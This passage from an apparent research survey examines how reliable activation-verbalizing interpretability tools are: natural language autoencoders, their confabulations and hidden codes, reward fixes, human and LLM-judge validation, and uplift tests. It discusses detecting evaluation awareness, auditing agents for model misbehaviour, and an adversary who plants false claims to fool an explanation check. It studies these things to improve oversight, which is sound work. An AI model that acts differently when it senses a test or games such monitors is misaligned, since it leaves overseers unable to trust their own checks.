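The wrong-mood verbalizer in the toy example used a private code, in which "angry" meant calm only to its reconstructor. The released NLAs seem mostly free of such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the paragraphs of explanations, paraphrased them and translated them into French, and FVE fell only slightly each time. Denamganaï had an outside model rewrite the explanations and found that the median rewrite moved the reconstruction by only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's explanation. About 5% of the rewrites did much more damage, and nothing in their wording distinguished them from the rest.

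Dingeto did find codes in small artificial NLAs, whose inputs came from templates so that he knew every fact in them. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. In one case, the wording filled a slot about something the model hadn't read yet, so the activation couldn't have contained the answer. A separately trained reconstructor exposed the codes, like the literal reader in the toy table. Flipping a coded claim affected the original reconstructor 53% to 89% of the time, but the new one only 8% to 23% of the time. Other developers could run this check on full-sized NLAs, although they would have to train a second reconstructor.

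### Reading for claims that recur

The easiest response is to give more weight to themes and repeated claims when reading NLA text, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise. They ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many times a claim in the final explanation also appeared in the earlier ones. Recurring claims were more likely to be true, which supports this advice.

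Checking whether a claim repeats across tokens is least useful where auditors most need help. It filters out made-up details that change from token to token, but not errors that recur at neighbouring tokens. A repeated claim about a plan or a motive may deserve more trust than an isolated one, but nobody has measured how much more.

### Editing the explanation

The reconstructor can also turn an edited explanation into an intervention, which is more useful than a score. In the carrot couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation and changed related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They reconstructed activations from the original and edited explanations, then added the scaled difference to the model's state at the line break. At a large enough scale, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or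 "house". The intervention worked about half the time. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked on Haiku 3.5.

A second experiment avoids the possibility that adding a "mouse" vector just makes the word "mouse" more likely. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt included a hint that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

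Both results are better evidence than a high FVE, because the model's behaviour could have failed to change. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state has a causal connection to the choice but object to calling it a belief, as they do with evaluation awareness. However, the vector comes from what the reconstructor has learned about the words, so it might push the model towards "mouse" even if the original explanation had been wrong about the rabbit. Repeating the edit on explanations known to be false would show how much of the effect depends on the explanation being right.

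### Rewarding more than a single guess

Lek and colleagues try to repair the objective itself. They point out that the standard reward ignores some true and useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and the text says that it points either east or west. That rules out half the possibilities. But the reconstructor has to return a single direction, and the average of east and west is zero, so its best guess is no better than before. In general, the lowest possible loss for an explanation z is

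2 − 2‖μ(z)‖,

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that fit z. Information that leaves this average unchanged earns nothing.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation mixed with random noise. The reconstructor must remove the noise using the text. If the noisy copy suggests either east or north, the words "east or west" tell the reconstructor that the direction is east. The verbalizer is rewarded for how much its text helps across many levels of noise, and in the four-direction example it gets credit for the one bit of information that the standard reward does not count.

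| Model | Assertion risk, standard NLA | Assertion risk, Flow-NLA | Writing defects, standard NLA | Writing defects, Flow-NLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA made the text more reliable on all three models while keeping most of its usefulness. Judges could classify the source and pick its continuation about as well as before, although predictions of whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification got slightly worse on two models. This suggests that informative text doesn't inevitably involve confabulation, but most checkable claims were still unsupported. The argument about averages also doesn't explain why false claims became rarer, since the new reward is still higher for whatever helps predict the activation, and Lek and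 colleagues say that it may reward unsupported wording too.

### Rewarding true claims

A more direct fix is to reward the verbalizer for claims that are true of the source text, but it may then learn to say less. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) illustrates false and vague explanations using a sentence about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, which Carl Reiner hosted in March 2002. A verbalizer might name the wrong host, or it might write only that "an award ceremony was held", which is true but omits nearly every specific detail.

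Bazzani and Mossing ran into this problem when they penalized false claims throughout training. The text contained fewer false claims but became vague and hedged. For a notice about a Korean language programme, their ordinary NLA incorrectly mentioned a student club at Loyola in Chicago, while the supervised one described an "academic event or presentation announcement" involving Korean language or culture.

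The researchers got better results by adding the reward only for the last 50 iterations, after 500 without it. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each explanation from 1 to 9 for how accurately it described the text so far and what might follow. Claims became substantially more accurate, and judged vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The main drawback was that the NLA became less likely to report a concept that they had artificially added to the model's activations. This loss is worrying because such a concept is in the model's state but not in the text.

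Opus 4.8 was also the judge that measured the improvement, with a different prompt. Lavie and colleagues warn against evaluating a translation system with a metric used in its training, and the same concern applies here. A different judge or a sample of human checks would make the result more convincing. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* uses a simpler version of the idea that needs no judge. It rewards named entities that match the source text exactly, and reports more truthful text with similar reconstruction on Qwen 3.6-27B.

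The larger limitation is that these rewards cover only claims someone can check against the text. Bazzani and Mossing instruct the judge that claims about the model's inner state "earn nothing and cost nothing". Improvements on checkable claims might carry over to the others. But the training could also make the explanations look more trustworthy without improving the claims an auditor cares about, and readers would then no longer see the obvious errors that now warn them to be careful.

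### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto first tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depended on. The reward went up, but he found no improvement in a separate check of individual claims, because the verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences. His alternative, RECAP, changes the model under study instead of the NLA. While that model learns to predict text, small linear classifiers must recover chosen facts from its activations, such as whether a certain word appeared recently. This decodability supervision pushes the model to store those facts in a form that a simple probe can read.

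In the artificial setting, NLAs trained on such models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. On Pythia-160M, a real but small model, the improvement was partial. The NLA's statements about which words had appeared were true 44% to 46% of the time, compared with about 6% without RECAP. The model's ability to predict text did not measurably decline with 64 chosen words, but it declined noticeably with 512.

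The probes were more useful than the improved text. A newly trained probe, checking the NLA's claims against the activation, ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time with RECAP, up from 82% without it. Dingeto then simulated an adversary who put a false word into an honest explanation, choosing the word that lowered the reconstruction score least. This removed about 87% of the drop in score that a lie would otherwise have caused. The probe read the activation, which the adversary could not change, and still ranked true claims above these lies 95% of the time with RECAP, but only 51% without it.

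The protection covers only the chosen facts. For words outside the list, the RECAP probe did no better than the ordinary one. Developers would also have to keep RECAP in a model's training throughout, since a few hundred steps of later fine-tuning without it wore the effect away. A fact can be readable without influencing the model. In Dingeto's tests, changing the activation barely affected behaviour. Finally, the classifiers need correct labels, which the text supplies for recent words but not for an intention to deceive.

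## Human raters and language-model judges

Many claims about a model's internals can't be checked against a reference text or a measurement, so researchers ask people or a language model to judge the explanation. NLG researchers have relied on human ratings for decades and know a good deal about how these ratings go wrong.

### What NLG researchers found when they asked people

NLG researchers tested BLEU and other metrics against human ratings, so faults in the ratings also affect what we know about the metrics. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) examined 165 NLG papers that reported human evaluations and found more than 200 terms for the qualities that raters judged. They concluded that human evaluation in NLG was "extremely confused" and urgently needed standard methods and terms.

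Inconsistent terms make results hard to compare. If one study finds a system's texts fluent and another finds them unnatural, the raters may disagree, or they may have answered different questions. Belz, Mille and Howcroft wrote in *Disentangling the properties of human evaluation methods* (2020) that it was generally unclear which evaluations were comparable or should give similar results on the same texts.

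Raters can also differ over what a single term means. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, citing Clark and colleagues (2021), note that evaluators usually have no specific training, so they choose their own criteria. Their rubric replaces one overall rating with a series of yes-or-no questions, and they left out "clarity" because they found it too vague. Raters in the ExBAN study of explanations judged two qualities, one of which was clarity.

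Ratings often come from crowdworkers, and those in Novikova and colleagues' study agreed only moderately with each other. Averaging ratings from many people removes much of the random variation, but it doesn't help if most of them misunderstand the question in the same way.

The ReproHum project tests whether human evaluations give the same results when another team repeats them. *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) repeated part of a 2020 study of explanations for fact-checking verdicts. For each of 40 inputs, people ranked one gold-standard explanation and two model-generated ones by coverage. The rankings differed slightly from the originals but supported the same main conclusions. This is encouraging, though it covers one quality in one study, and ranking three texts is easier than giving each an absolute score.

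*With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) describes a ReproHum attempt to repeat an evaluation of a tool that detects when a machine translation adds or omits information. The original evaluation covered translation from English into Chinese and German, but the repeat covered only German because few skilled annotators were available. Evaluations of explanations of model internals could face the same problem, since people who can interpret an attention pattern are probably harder to find than people who can read German.

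### Agreement that chance would produce

Two raters can agree on nearly every item without either of them judging well. Cohen's kappa, the most common correction for this, compares their agreement with what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of items on which they agree. The expected share p_e assumes that each rater gives the same number of each answer as before, but assigns the answers to items at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

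Suppose a person and an automatic grader both judge whether each of 186 explanations shows that a model knows it is being tested. If they disagree on six, their raw agreement is 97%.

| Case | Both say yes | Only the person says yes | Only the grader says yes | Both say no | κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The grader always says no | 0 | 6 | 0 | 180 | 0 |
| Yes is rare for both | 3 | 3 | 3 | 177 | 0.48 |
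| Yes and no are equally common | 90 | 3 | 3 | 90 | 0.94 |

If a person answers "no" in 97% of cases, a grader that always answers "no" agrees with the person 97% of the time but finds none of the positive cases. When "yes" is rare for both, the grader finds only half of the positive cases, and half of the cases it flags are wrong. When one answer is rare, changing a few labels can also change κ substantially. The four counts (both "yes", both "no", and the two kinds of disagreement) are therefore more informative than either κ or the raw percentage.

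### Few raters, and mostly strong examples

Feldhus and Kopf found in their 2025 survey that human evaluation is less common in research on model internals than in related areas of language research. They suggest this is because labeling a component that responds to several concepts is expensive and often ambiguous, and because the field has traditionally written for experts who debug models.

The survey lists ten studies that used simulation scores and seven that asked people to judge explanations. Depending on the study, people rated correctness, preference, readability, the number of concepts a feature represents, plausibility or faithfulness. Research on explaining model internals may be starting to repeat NLG's problem with terms on a smaller scale.

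In the most common design, raters see passages that strongly activate a feature and say whether the description is a correct and plausible summary. They can judge whether the passages have something in common and whether the description names it, but not whether the description is too broad, because they never see passages that fit the description and don't activate the feature.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B, where one feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. GPT-5 described the feature as "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'". "Hates" is such a verb, so a rater who saw only film titles with that word would have no reason to object. But when a language model used the description to write a sentence about an analyst who checks figures and signs a report, the feature didn't respond at all.

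Strong examples also don't show what a feature does to the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that responds mainly to sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it made the model write about war. Together, these results suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A rater who sees only the business sentences can't work this out.

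Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked six graduate students to rate descriptions of 100 features in Gemma 2 2B on how well they described what activates the feature and, separately, how well they described its effect on the output. The students' ratings largely matched the automatic results. Descriptions that drew on both activating passages and the words a feature promotes did best on both questions. The researchers warn that the first question may favour descriptions based on activating passages, because the students compared those descriptions with the data they came from.

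### A human test with right answers

He and colleagues avoid much of this trouble in their evaluation by asking people to use a description instead of rating it. Three annotators each worked through 50 features. For each feature, they read a description and two similar texts, one that strongly activated the feature and one that didn't activate it, then chose the text they thought had activated it. The researchers hid which method had produced the description and randomised the order of the texts.

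Someone who guessed would get 25 of the 50 right on average. The table shows how many the annotators got right with descriptions from each method, and how far each method was behind SAEExplainer, the researchers' own system. The last two columns give approximate 95% margins of error for the gap. They come from the formula

margin = 1.96 × 50 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two methods' shares of correct answers and n is the number of independent judgements per method. This is 150 if all three annotators' answers are independent, but it could be as low as 50 if they saw the same features and nearly always gave the same answers.

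| Source of descriptions | Average correct out of 50 | Gap to SAEExplainer | Margin if n = 150 | Margin if n = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuronpedia's default | 31.00 | 12.67 | ±4.7 | ±8.2 |
| Activation oracle | 31.67 | 12.00 | ±4.7 | ±8.1 |
| GPT | 37.33 | 6.33 | ±4.4 | ±7.6 |
| Claude | 40.67 | 3.00 | ±4.1 | ±7.1 |
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 | | | |

SAEExplainer's descriptions were clearly more helpful than Neuronpedia's default ones. The evidence that they were better than Claude's is weak, because the gap is smaller than the margin of error in both columns. If the methods described the same features, comparing them feature by feature could give a smaller margin of error.

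He and colleagues made that kind of comparison for their automatic scores, using 300 features. On a test of whether descriptions match a feature's effect on the output, SAEExplainer led GPT-5 by 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0 to 12. It also led Claude by 6 points in the human study, which used only 50 features.

A score of 31 out of 50 also overstates how many answers the annotators knew, since they could get about half right by guessing. If they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew about 12 answers and guessed half of the other 38 correctly. By the same reasoning, they knew about 37 answers when they used SAEExplainer's descriptions.

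### People who check the graders

Often people check a language model's ratings on a small sample, and the model rates everything else. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score each feature from 1 to 5 for how consistent a pattern its activating passages showed. Human annotators scored 100 of the features with the same instructions. They matched GPT-4o's score on 91, differed by one point on 7 and differed by two points on 2.

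GPT-4o's average score for the researchers' own method was 4.44, so high scores overall could explain some of this agreement, but not all of it. If both sets of scores had the same distribution and averaged 4.44, chance agreement would be at most about 76%, and κ would still be at least 0.63.

The evidence for a second task is weaker. The annotators and GPT-4o also sorted the features into four types, but the researchers compared only the totals. For example, people assigned 31% of features to the type that responds to one word or word family, and GPT-4o assigned 33%. Totals can match even when the individual labels don't. Labels assigned at random in the reported proportions would give the same totals but agree on only 31% of features.

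Even perfect agreement between the annotators and GPT-4o would validate GPT-4o only as a judge of how consistent the activating passages are. Both judged the same kind of evidence under the same rubric, so both could miss that a description is too broad.

#### The grader for evaluation awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a harder judgment to check. They used a grader to decide whether NLA explanations showed that Claude Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested. For each transcript, they took explanations at 50 random tokens and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the grader flagged any of them. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. The invented example above uses the same numbers, and it shows that 97% agreement could correspond to a κ of 0, 0.48 or 0.94.

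The results on ordinary transcripts are more informative. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of explanations that showed no awareness, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 78% of transcripts with 50 such explanations each (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). It flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The grader therefore seems to raise few false alarms on ordinary coding work.

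Exam questions may be harder for the grader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the main difficulty was distinguishing explanations that refer to a test from those that only describe a task's format or subject. They count "MMLU-style question conventions" as awareness, but not "Indian chemistry exam format". Someone else could reasonably say both phrases only describe the format. Ordinary coding transcripts contain few exam questions, so a low false-alarm rate on them doesn't show how well the grader handles such questions.

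The two people who checked the grader also co-wrote the study. Their agreement with it shows that the grader applied the distinction roughly as they intended. They could test whether the distinction itself is clear by giving the written instructions to people outside the project and seeing whether those people apply it the same way.

#### The grader for auditing reports

In their auditing experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge whether each agent's report had found the root cause of a model's misbehaviour. They started with an older rubric and added a clause crediting evidence from model internals, which they thought the rubric undervalued. Two authors graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until Claude's grades matched theirs. They then froze the rubric and applied it to every run.

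Freezing the rubric was good practice because it stopped the researchers from adjusting it further in response to the results. But agreement on the 22 reports can't show how accurate the grader is on new ones, because the researchers changed the rubric to produce that agreement. To measure that accuracy, they would need to grade a new sample by hand. Even if the grader made no errors on 22 new reports, its error rate could still be as high as about 13%, at 95% confidence.

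The added clause might also favour agents with NLAs, since an NLA supplies the kind of evidence that earns credit under it. But ignoring such evidence would have been unfair to agents without access to training data. The clause also applied to agents that used SAEs, and their success rate didn't reliably improve, so the more generous rubric is unlikely to be the whole reason that NLAs helped.

### Biases of language-model judges

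Some LLM judges favour the answer presented first, the longer answer, or text that they or a related model wrote. How much these biases matter depends on the options the judge is comparing.

In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test, GPT-4o mini both wrote the descriptions and picked which of three sets of texts came from amplifying the described feature. The models under study generated the texts, so a preference for its own writing can't easily determine which set GPT-4o mini picks. A preference for the first set could affect the choice, but He and colleagues removed that risk in their version by putting the sets in random order. The original version also has a subtler risk, because GPT-4o mini may describe a feature in a way that it finds easy to match to the texts but other readers don't.

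Asking a judge which text is better gives less protection. Zeng and colleagues amplified or suppressed features they had identified as helpful or harmful, and GPT-4o compared the model's new response with the original. For one common type of SAE, GPT-4o preferred the new response only 26% of the time when they amplified helpful features and only 34% of the time when they suppressed them. If amplifying and suppressing a feature both make responses worse, the judge may be reacting to damage from the intervention rather than to what the feature represents.

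Anthropic's work on NLAs uses Claude models at nearly every step, from training the verbalizers to checking their claims. In the auditing experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports.

A general preference for Claude's writing is less of a problem when comparing reports written with and without NLAs, because Sonnet 4.6 wrote both groups of reports and the preference would raise the scores of both. It is harder to rule out that Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 give too much weight to the same weak evidence. If they do, an NLA that supplied more of this evidence would raise the success rate without improving the investigations.

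Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could test for this by having people and a judge from another developer grade a sample of the reports. A similar comparison already exists for confabulation. Lek and colleagues used a DeepSeek judge and found, as Anthropic did with a Claude judge, that false claims didn't become rarer during training, so that result probably doesn't depend on Claude judging its own model family.

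### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues (2025) proposed the alternative annotator test for deciding whether an LLM judge can replace human annotators. It compares the judge with each person in turn:

1. Set one annotator aside.
2. On each item, compare how well the judge and that annotator match the remaining annotators' answers.
3. Give a win to whichever matches better, or to both if they tie.
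4. Test whether the judge's share of wins is greater than the annotator's share minus a margin ε.
5. Repeat this for every annotator.

The winning rate is the share of annotators against whom the judge passes, and it must be at least one half. The margin ε makes the test easier for the judge because human annotators cost more than the judge does.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues applied the test to their GPT-4o mini judge. Three graduate students did the judge's task for 100 features, half from Llama 3.1 8B and half from Gemma 2 2B. With the margin ε set to 0.15, the judge had a winning rate of 1, with a p-value of 0.03. This is some of the most careful validation of a judge in research on feature descriptions, but it doesn't establish the researchers' claim that the judge outperformed the students. A judge can pass with this margin even if its share of wins is somewhat lower than a person's.

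The test also compares the judge with the other annotators' answers, so a judge can pass easily when the annotators do poor work. Suppose the students and the judge all picked one of the three sets at random. With 100 features and a margin of 0.15, the judge would have roughly a 70% chance of passing against any one student, before correcting for testing several students.

The students' task was hard, though there is no reason to think that they guessed. For each feature, they had to compare 36 short texts in three sets of 12, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that people struggle to notice subtle changes across so many texts. The researchers knew which feature they had amplified to produce each set, and those known answers are a better standard than the students' answers. Scoring both the students and the judge against them would show which was more accurate.

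### When a few experts or a judge are enough

The best case for small panels is that many questions about model internals require expertise more than a range of opinions. For example, determining whether an attention head copies names requires someone who can read an attention pattern, so two or three experts are more useful than a hundred crowdworkers who lack that skill. Even so, published expert labels have sometimes turned out to be ambiguous. Experts should also judge whether an explanation is readable if it is meant for them.

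Small panels can still give unreliable results if they rate too few explanations. Adding annotators would not have made He and colleagues' 50 features more representative of the rest. With 300 features, even the more cautious margin of error for the gap between SAEExplainer and Claude would fall from 7.1 to about 2.9 answers out of 50, slightly less than the observed gap.

An LLM judge can make larger samples practical. In Galvan-Sosa and colleagues' study of written explanations, an LLM judge rated 4,140 explanations alone and another 920 alongside two people. Researchers can use the 920 to estimate how often the judge is wrong, then apply that estimate to the other 4,140 if the two groups are similar. This works well for judging whether a source text supports a statement, because the human raters can check the text.

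A judge with a substantial error rate can also be good enough for a comparison if it makes the same errors in both conditions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using their measure of evaluation awareness this way, to compare tests and conditions rather than to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

Their experiments differ in how well they meet that condition. In one, they rewrote test questions to look like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The grader flagged the rewritten versions usually less often than the originals and never more often. The model may have been less suspicious, but the new versions also contained less exam formatting, which the grader could mistake for awareness.

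The steering experiment is less open to this objection because it left the prompts unchanged. Pushing the model's internal state towards or away from awareness of testing made the grader's counts rise or fall as expected on all six evaluations. The same imperfect grader therefore gives better evidence when the experiment doesn't change the feature of the text that causes its errors.

For claims about motives, agreement between careful readers or judges establishes only what an NLA paragraph means, not whether the model had the motive.

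## What explanations add to the input text and prior knowledge

Suppose someone asks a model about a reaction they ran in a fume hood, and an NLA's explanation describes the user as a chemist. The model may have inferred this, and the verbalizer may have decoded the inference from the activation. Or the verbalizer may have decoded only the words "fume hood" and made the inference itself. A rater would approve of the explanation in both cases because it fits the prompt. But in the second case, a careful reader could have written the same explanation from the prompt alone.

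*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) defines privileged information as information that someone can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. The rest of an explanation comes from the input text or from what the explanation's writer already knew.

### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues tested two methods that predate NLAs. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about another model's activations for a whole input, much as an activation oracle does. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into a prompt such as "The name of the city is" and lets the model continue. Earlier studies had evaluated both methods on questions about simple facts, such as a country's currency or a star's constellation.

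Li and colleagues added a baseline in which the same model received the text and the question but no activations. The table shows the share of questions each approach answered correctly.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Reading the activations gave no overall advantage, so these questions can't show whether a method finds anything beyond the input. Feature scoring has the same weakness, as the explanation-free rules showed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their five tests of NLAs, where they expect a language model given the full input to score highly. They use the tests to compare NLAs with one another, which is reasonable, but a rising score doesn't show that an NLA adds anything to the transcript.

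A tie doesn't prove that LIT was relying on the input text either, so Li and colleagues checked whether it could have done so. They trained a separate model to rebuild the text from activations, then answered the questions from the rebuilt text. With activations from the whole input, this worked about as well as LIT, at 64% on average. With a single activation, the average was between 23% and 31%, depending on the models used.

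The second result matters for NLAs, which read one activation at a time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a verbalizer with so little input is less able to make its own inferences than a model that sees the whole transcript. The drop from 64% supports this argument, though one activation was still enough to answer roughly a quarter of the questions.

### Whose knowledge the verbalizer reports

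To separate the verbalizer's knowledge from the target model's, Li and colleagues invented people with six attributes each, including a home country and a favourite food. They fine-tuned the target on biographies of these people and interviews with them, but didn't show these texts to the verbalizer. In one version, the attributes fitted the stereotypes that go with each name. In another, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and in a third they used fantasy names and attributes.

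LIT named the right country 72% of the time when people's names were a clue, 3% of the time after the facts were shuffled, and never for the fantasy people. It seems to have guessed from the names. When the target model had learned the shuffled facts, the verbalizer's answers matched the original stereotypes better than they matched those facts.

Another possible explanation for the zero on fantasy people is that the activations didn't contain the facts in a usable form. In a follow-up with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a simple probe trained on the activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time. A verbalizer can't report facts that are missing from the activations, although it could decline to answer.

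The reverse experiment avoids this problem. Li and colleagues taught the verbalizer about the fantasy people and used a target that had not been trained on them. LIT answered correctly 27% of the time on average, compared with 24% when the target had been trained on them too. Lucky guesses probably account for part of both figures, but the target's knowledge seems to have made no difference.

The models were small and the methods older, so the numbers may not carry over to NLAs. The underlying problem could, because an NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target and has nearly all of the target's knowledge. If the verbalizer fills a gap from its own knowledge, the target will often have that knowledge too, but the claim wouldn't show that the target was using it at the token in question.

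### An agent that had seen the answer

Prior knowledge causes a different problem for agents that explain circuits. The natural way to evaluate them is to check whether they reach the same conclusions as experts, but language models train on the published papers that contain those conclusions, so an agent could recall them instead of working them out.

Haklay and colleagues collected six circuit analyses, including the GPT-2 small circuit that completes sentences with the right name and a circuit in LLaMA-7B that tracks which object is in which box. Their agent wrote a description of each component, and GPT-5 then chose which of the experts' descriptions best matched the agent's. Haklay and colleagues call the results competitive, but say the agent didn't consistently match the experts. A simpler system, which received a fixed set of results and couldn't run experiments, did about as well.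 The experts had sorted each circuit's components into two to seven groups, so a random choice would be right between one-seventh and half of the time.

The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, what it knew about the name circuit. Without running any experiments, it listed attention heads by layer and number, with their roles. This knowledge hadn't been obvious from the agent's work, because the agent never said that it recognized the task and mostly used its own terms. GPT-5, the judge, could also recall much of the circuit. For the box-tracking circuit, Claude said that it didn't know the published findings, but its guess at how such a circuit would work was broadly similar to them.

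Knowing the answer doesn't mean that the agent relied on it. To find out, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results by mixing them with a randomly shuffled copy:

corrupted result = (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled.

If the agent were reciting from memory, corrupting its evidence should have made little difference. Accuracy fell substantially once α went above 0.7, so the agent must have been using the evidence. At lower noise levels, accuracy barely changed, either because the agent remembered the answer or because it could still see the pattern through the noise. For example, the name mover head put 0.87 of its attention on the recipient's name on some prompts. With α at 0.6, the name would keep about 0.35 and a random token would get about 0.52. A single result would be misleading, but over ten prompts the name would keep appearing while the random token changed. A more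 direct test would be to give the agent one head's results under another head's number.

The experts' labels have problems too. One head in Pythia-160M has the published label "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show it attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. That is still far more often than chance, so the label describes a real tendency. But an agent that reported the exceptions could lose marks because its description, though more accurate, didn't match the label.

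The box-tracking circuit has a similar problem on a larger scale. The original researchers labelled 40 heads as "value fetchers", which should attend to the object in the relevant box. Across 500 examples, the share in which a head attended most strongly to that object ranged from 2% to 90%, depending on the head.

As a partial alternative to expert labels, Haklay and colleagues tested the agent's grouping of heads against the model itself. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They measured this change for every pair of heads and used the results to give each grouping a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when heads are more similar to others in their own group than to heads outside it. Random groupings averaged −0.28 to −0.18 across five tasks, the agent's −0.13 to 0.07, and the experts' 0.02 to 0.21. The score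 tests only which heads belong together. A correct group with a wrong description would score just as well, and so would a grouping the agent remembered rather than inferred.

### Usefulness as a test

Whether an explanation helps someone do a task is a stronger test, because it largely avoids the question of where the information came from. NLG researchers call this task-based evaluation. For an explanation of internals, the comparison should be with someone who already has the transcript:

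uplift = score with the transcript and the explanation − score with the transcript alone.

An explanation that only repeats the prompt should give a capable reader no uplift, however well it is written.

A suitable task is predicting what the model would do if the prompt were different. Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed this in 2023 under the name counterfactual simulatability. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, give an example in which Gemma-3-27B explained a piece of code containing this function:

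randomNum(max, min) = floor(random() × max) + min.

In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave the range of values returned by randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is actually 2 to 11. One explanation is that the names "max" and "min" caused the error. If so, replacing them with "a" and "b" should prevent it, and with the new names the error occurred in only one of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues built a pipeline called CHIVE to produce such cases in bulk. It runs a model on prompts, mostly from real conversations, and Claude Opus 4.6 picks out unexpected behaviour. Opus then edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. An edit counts as making a difference if it changes the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if the change is at most 15 points. The right answers come from these measurements, so they don't depend on anyone's opinion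 of why the model behaved as it did.

### No uplift on natural behaviours

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In other runs, Claude could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE with descriptions of its features. The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 edits to Gemma's prompts, where guessing would score 0.5. The researchers also ran the same test on two other predictors.

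| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and Gemini did much worse with the NLA. The tools also didn't help when Qwen3-8B was the target, or when Opus could make more calls and read more tokens. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 optimize the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but that didn't help either. Karvonen led the earlier work on activation oracles, and the other three researchers co-wrote the NLA paper, so they had little reason to want this result.

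The tools did affect Opus's answers. With the NLA, it changed its yes-or-no answer on 16% of the edits that mattered and 10% of those that didn't. More than 80% of these changes were from predicting an effect to predicting none. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

In one case from an earlier run, a user asked what kinds of goals Twitch streamers set, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting in an unrelated tool. The NLA's text for those tokens was about famous streamers, and xqc is one. Opus concluded that Gemma had picked a well-known name and that changing the default would have no effect. Changing it did have an effect, and Opus had been closer to the right answer before it read the NLA's text.

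The NLA helped in another case, where Gemma recommended a model called MiniLM for a chatbot even though MiniLM can't generate text. Opus was undecided at first about whether a reminder that the chatbot must reply in natural language would help. The NLA's text showed no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that don't, so Opus correctly predicted that the reminder would make no difference.

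Karvonen and colleagues searched the NLA text for statements that the edited part of the prompt caused the behaviour. In a subset of 479 edits that changed the behaviour, they found such a statement for only three. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of the edits that changed the behaviour and 30% of those that didn't. Adding these clues to Opus's predictions raised the AUROC by only 0.001, so Opus could apparently get the same information from the transcript.

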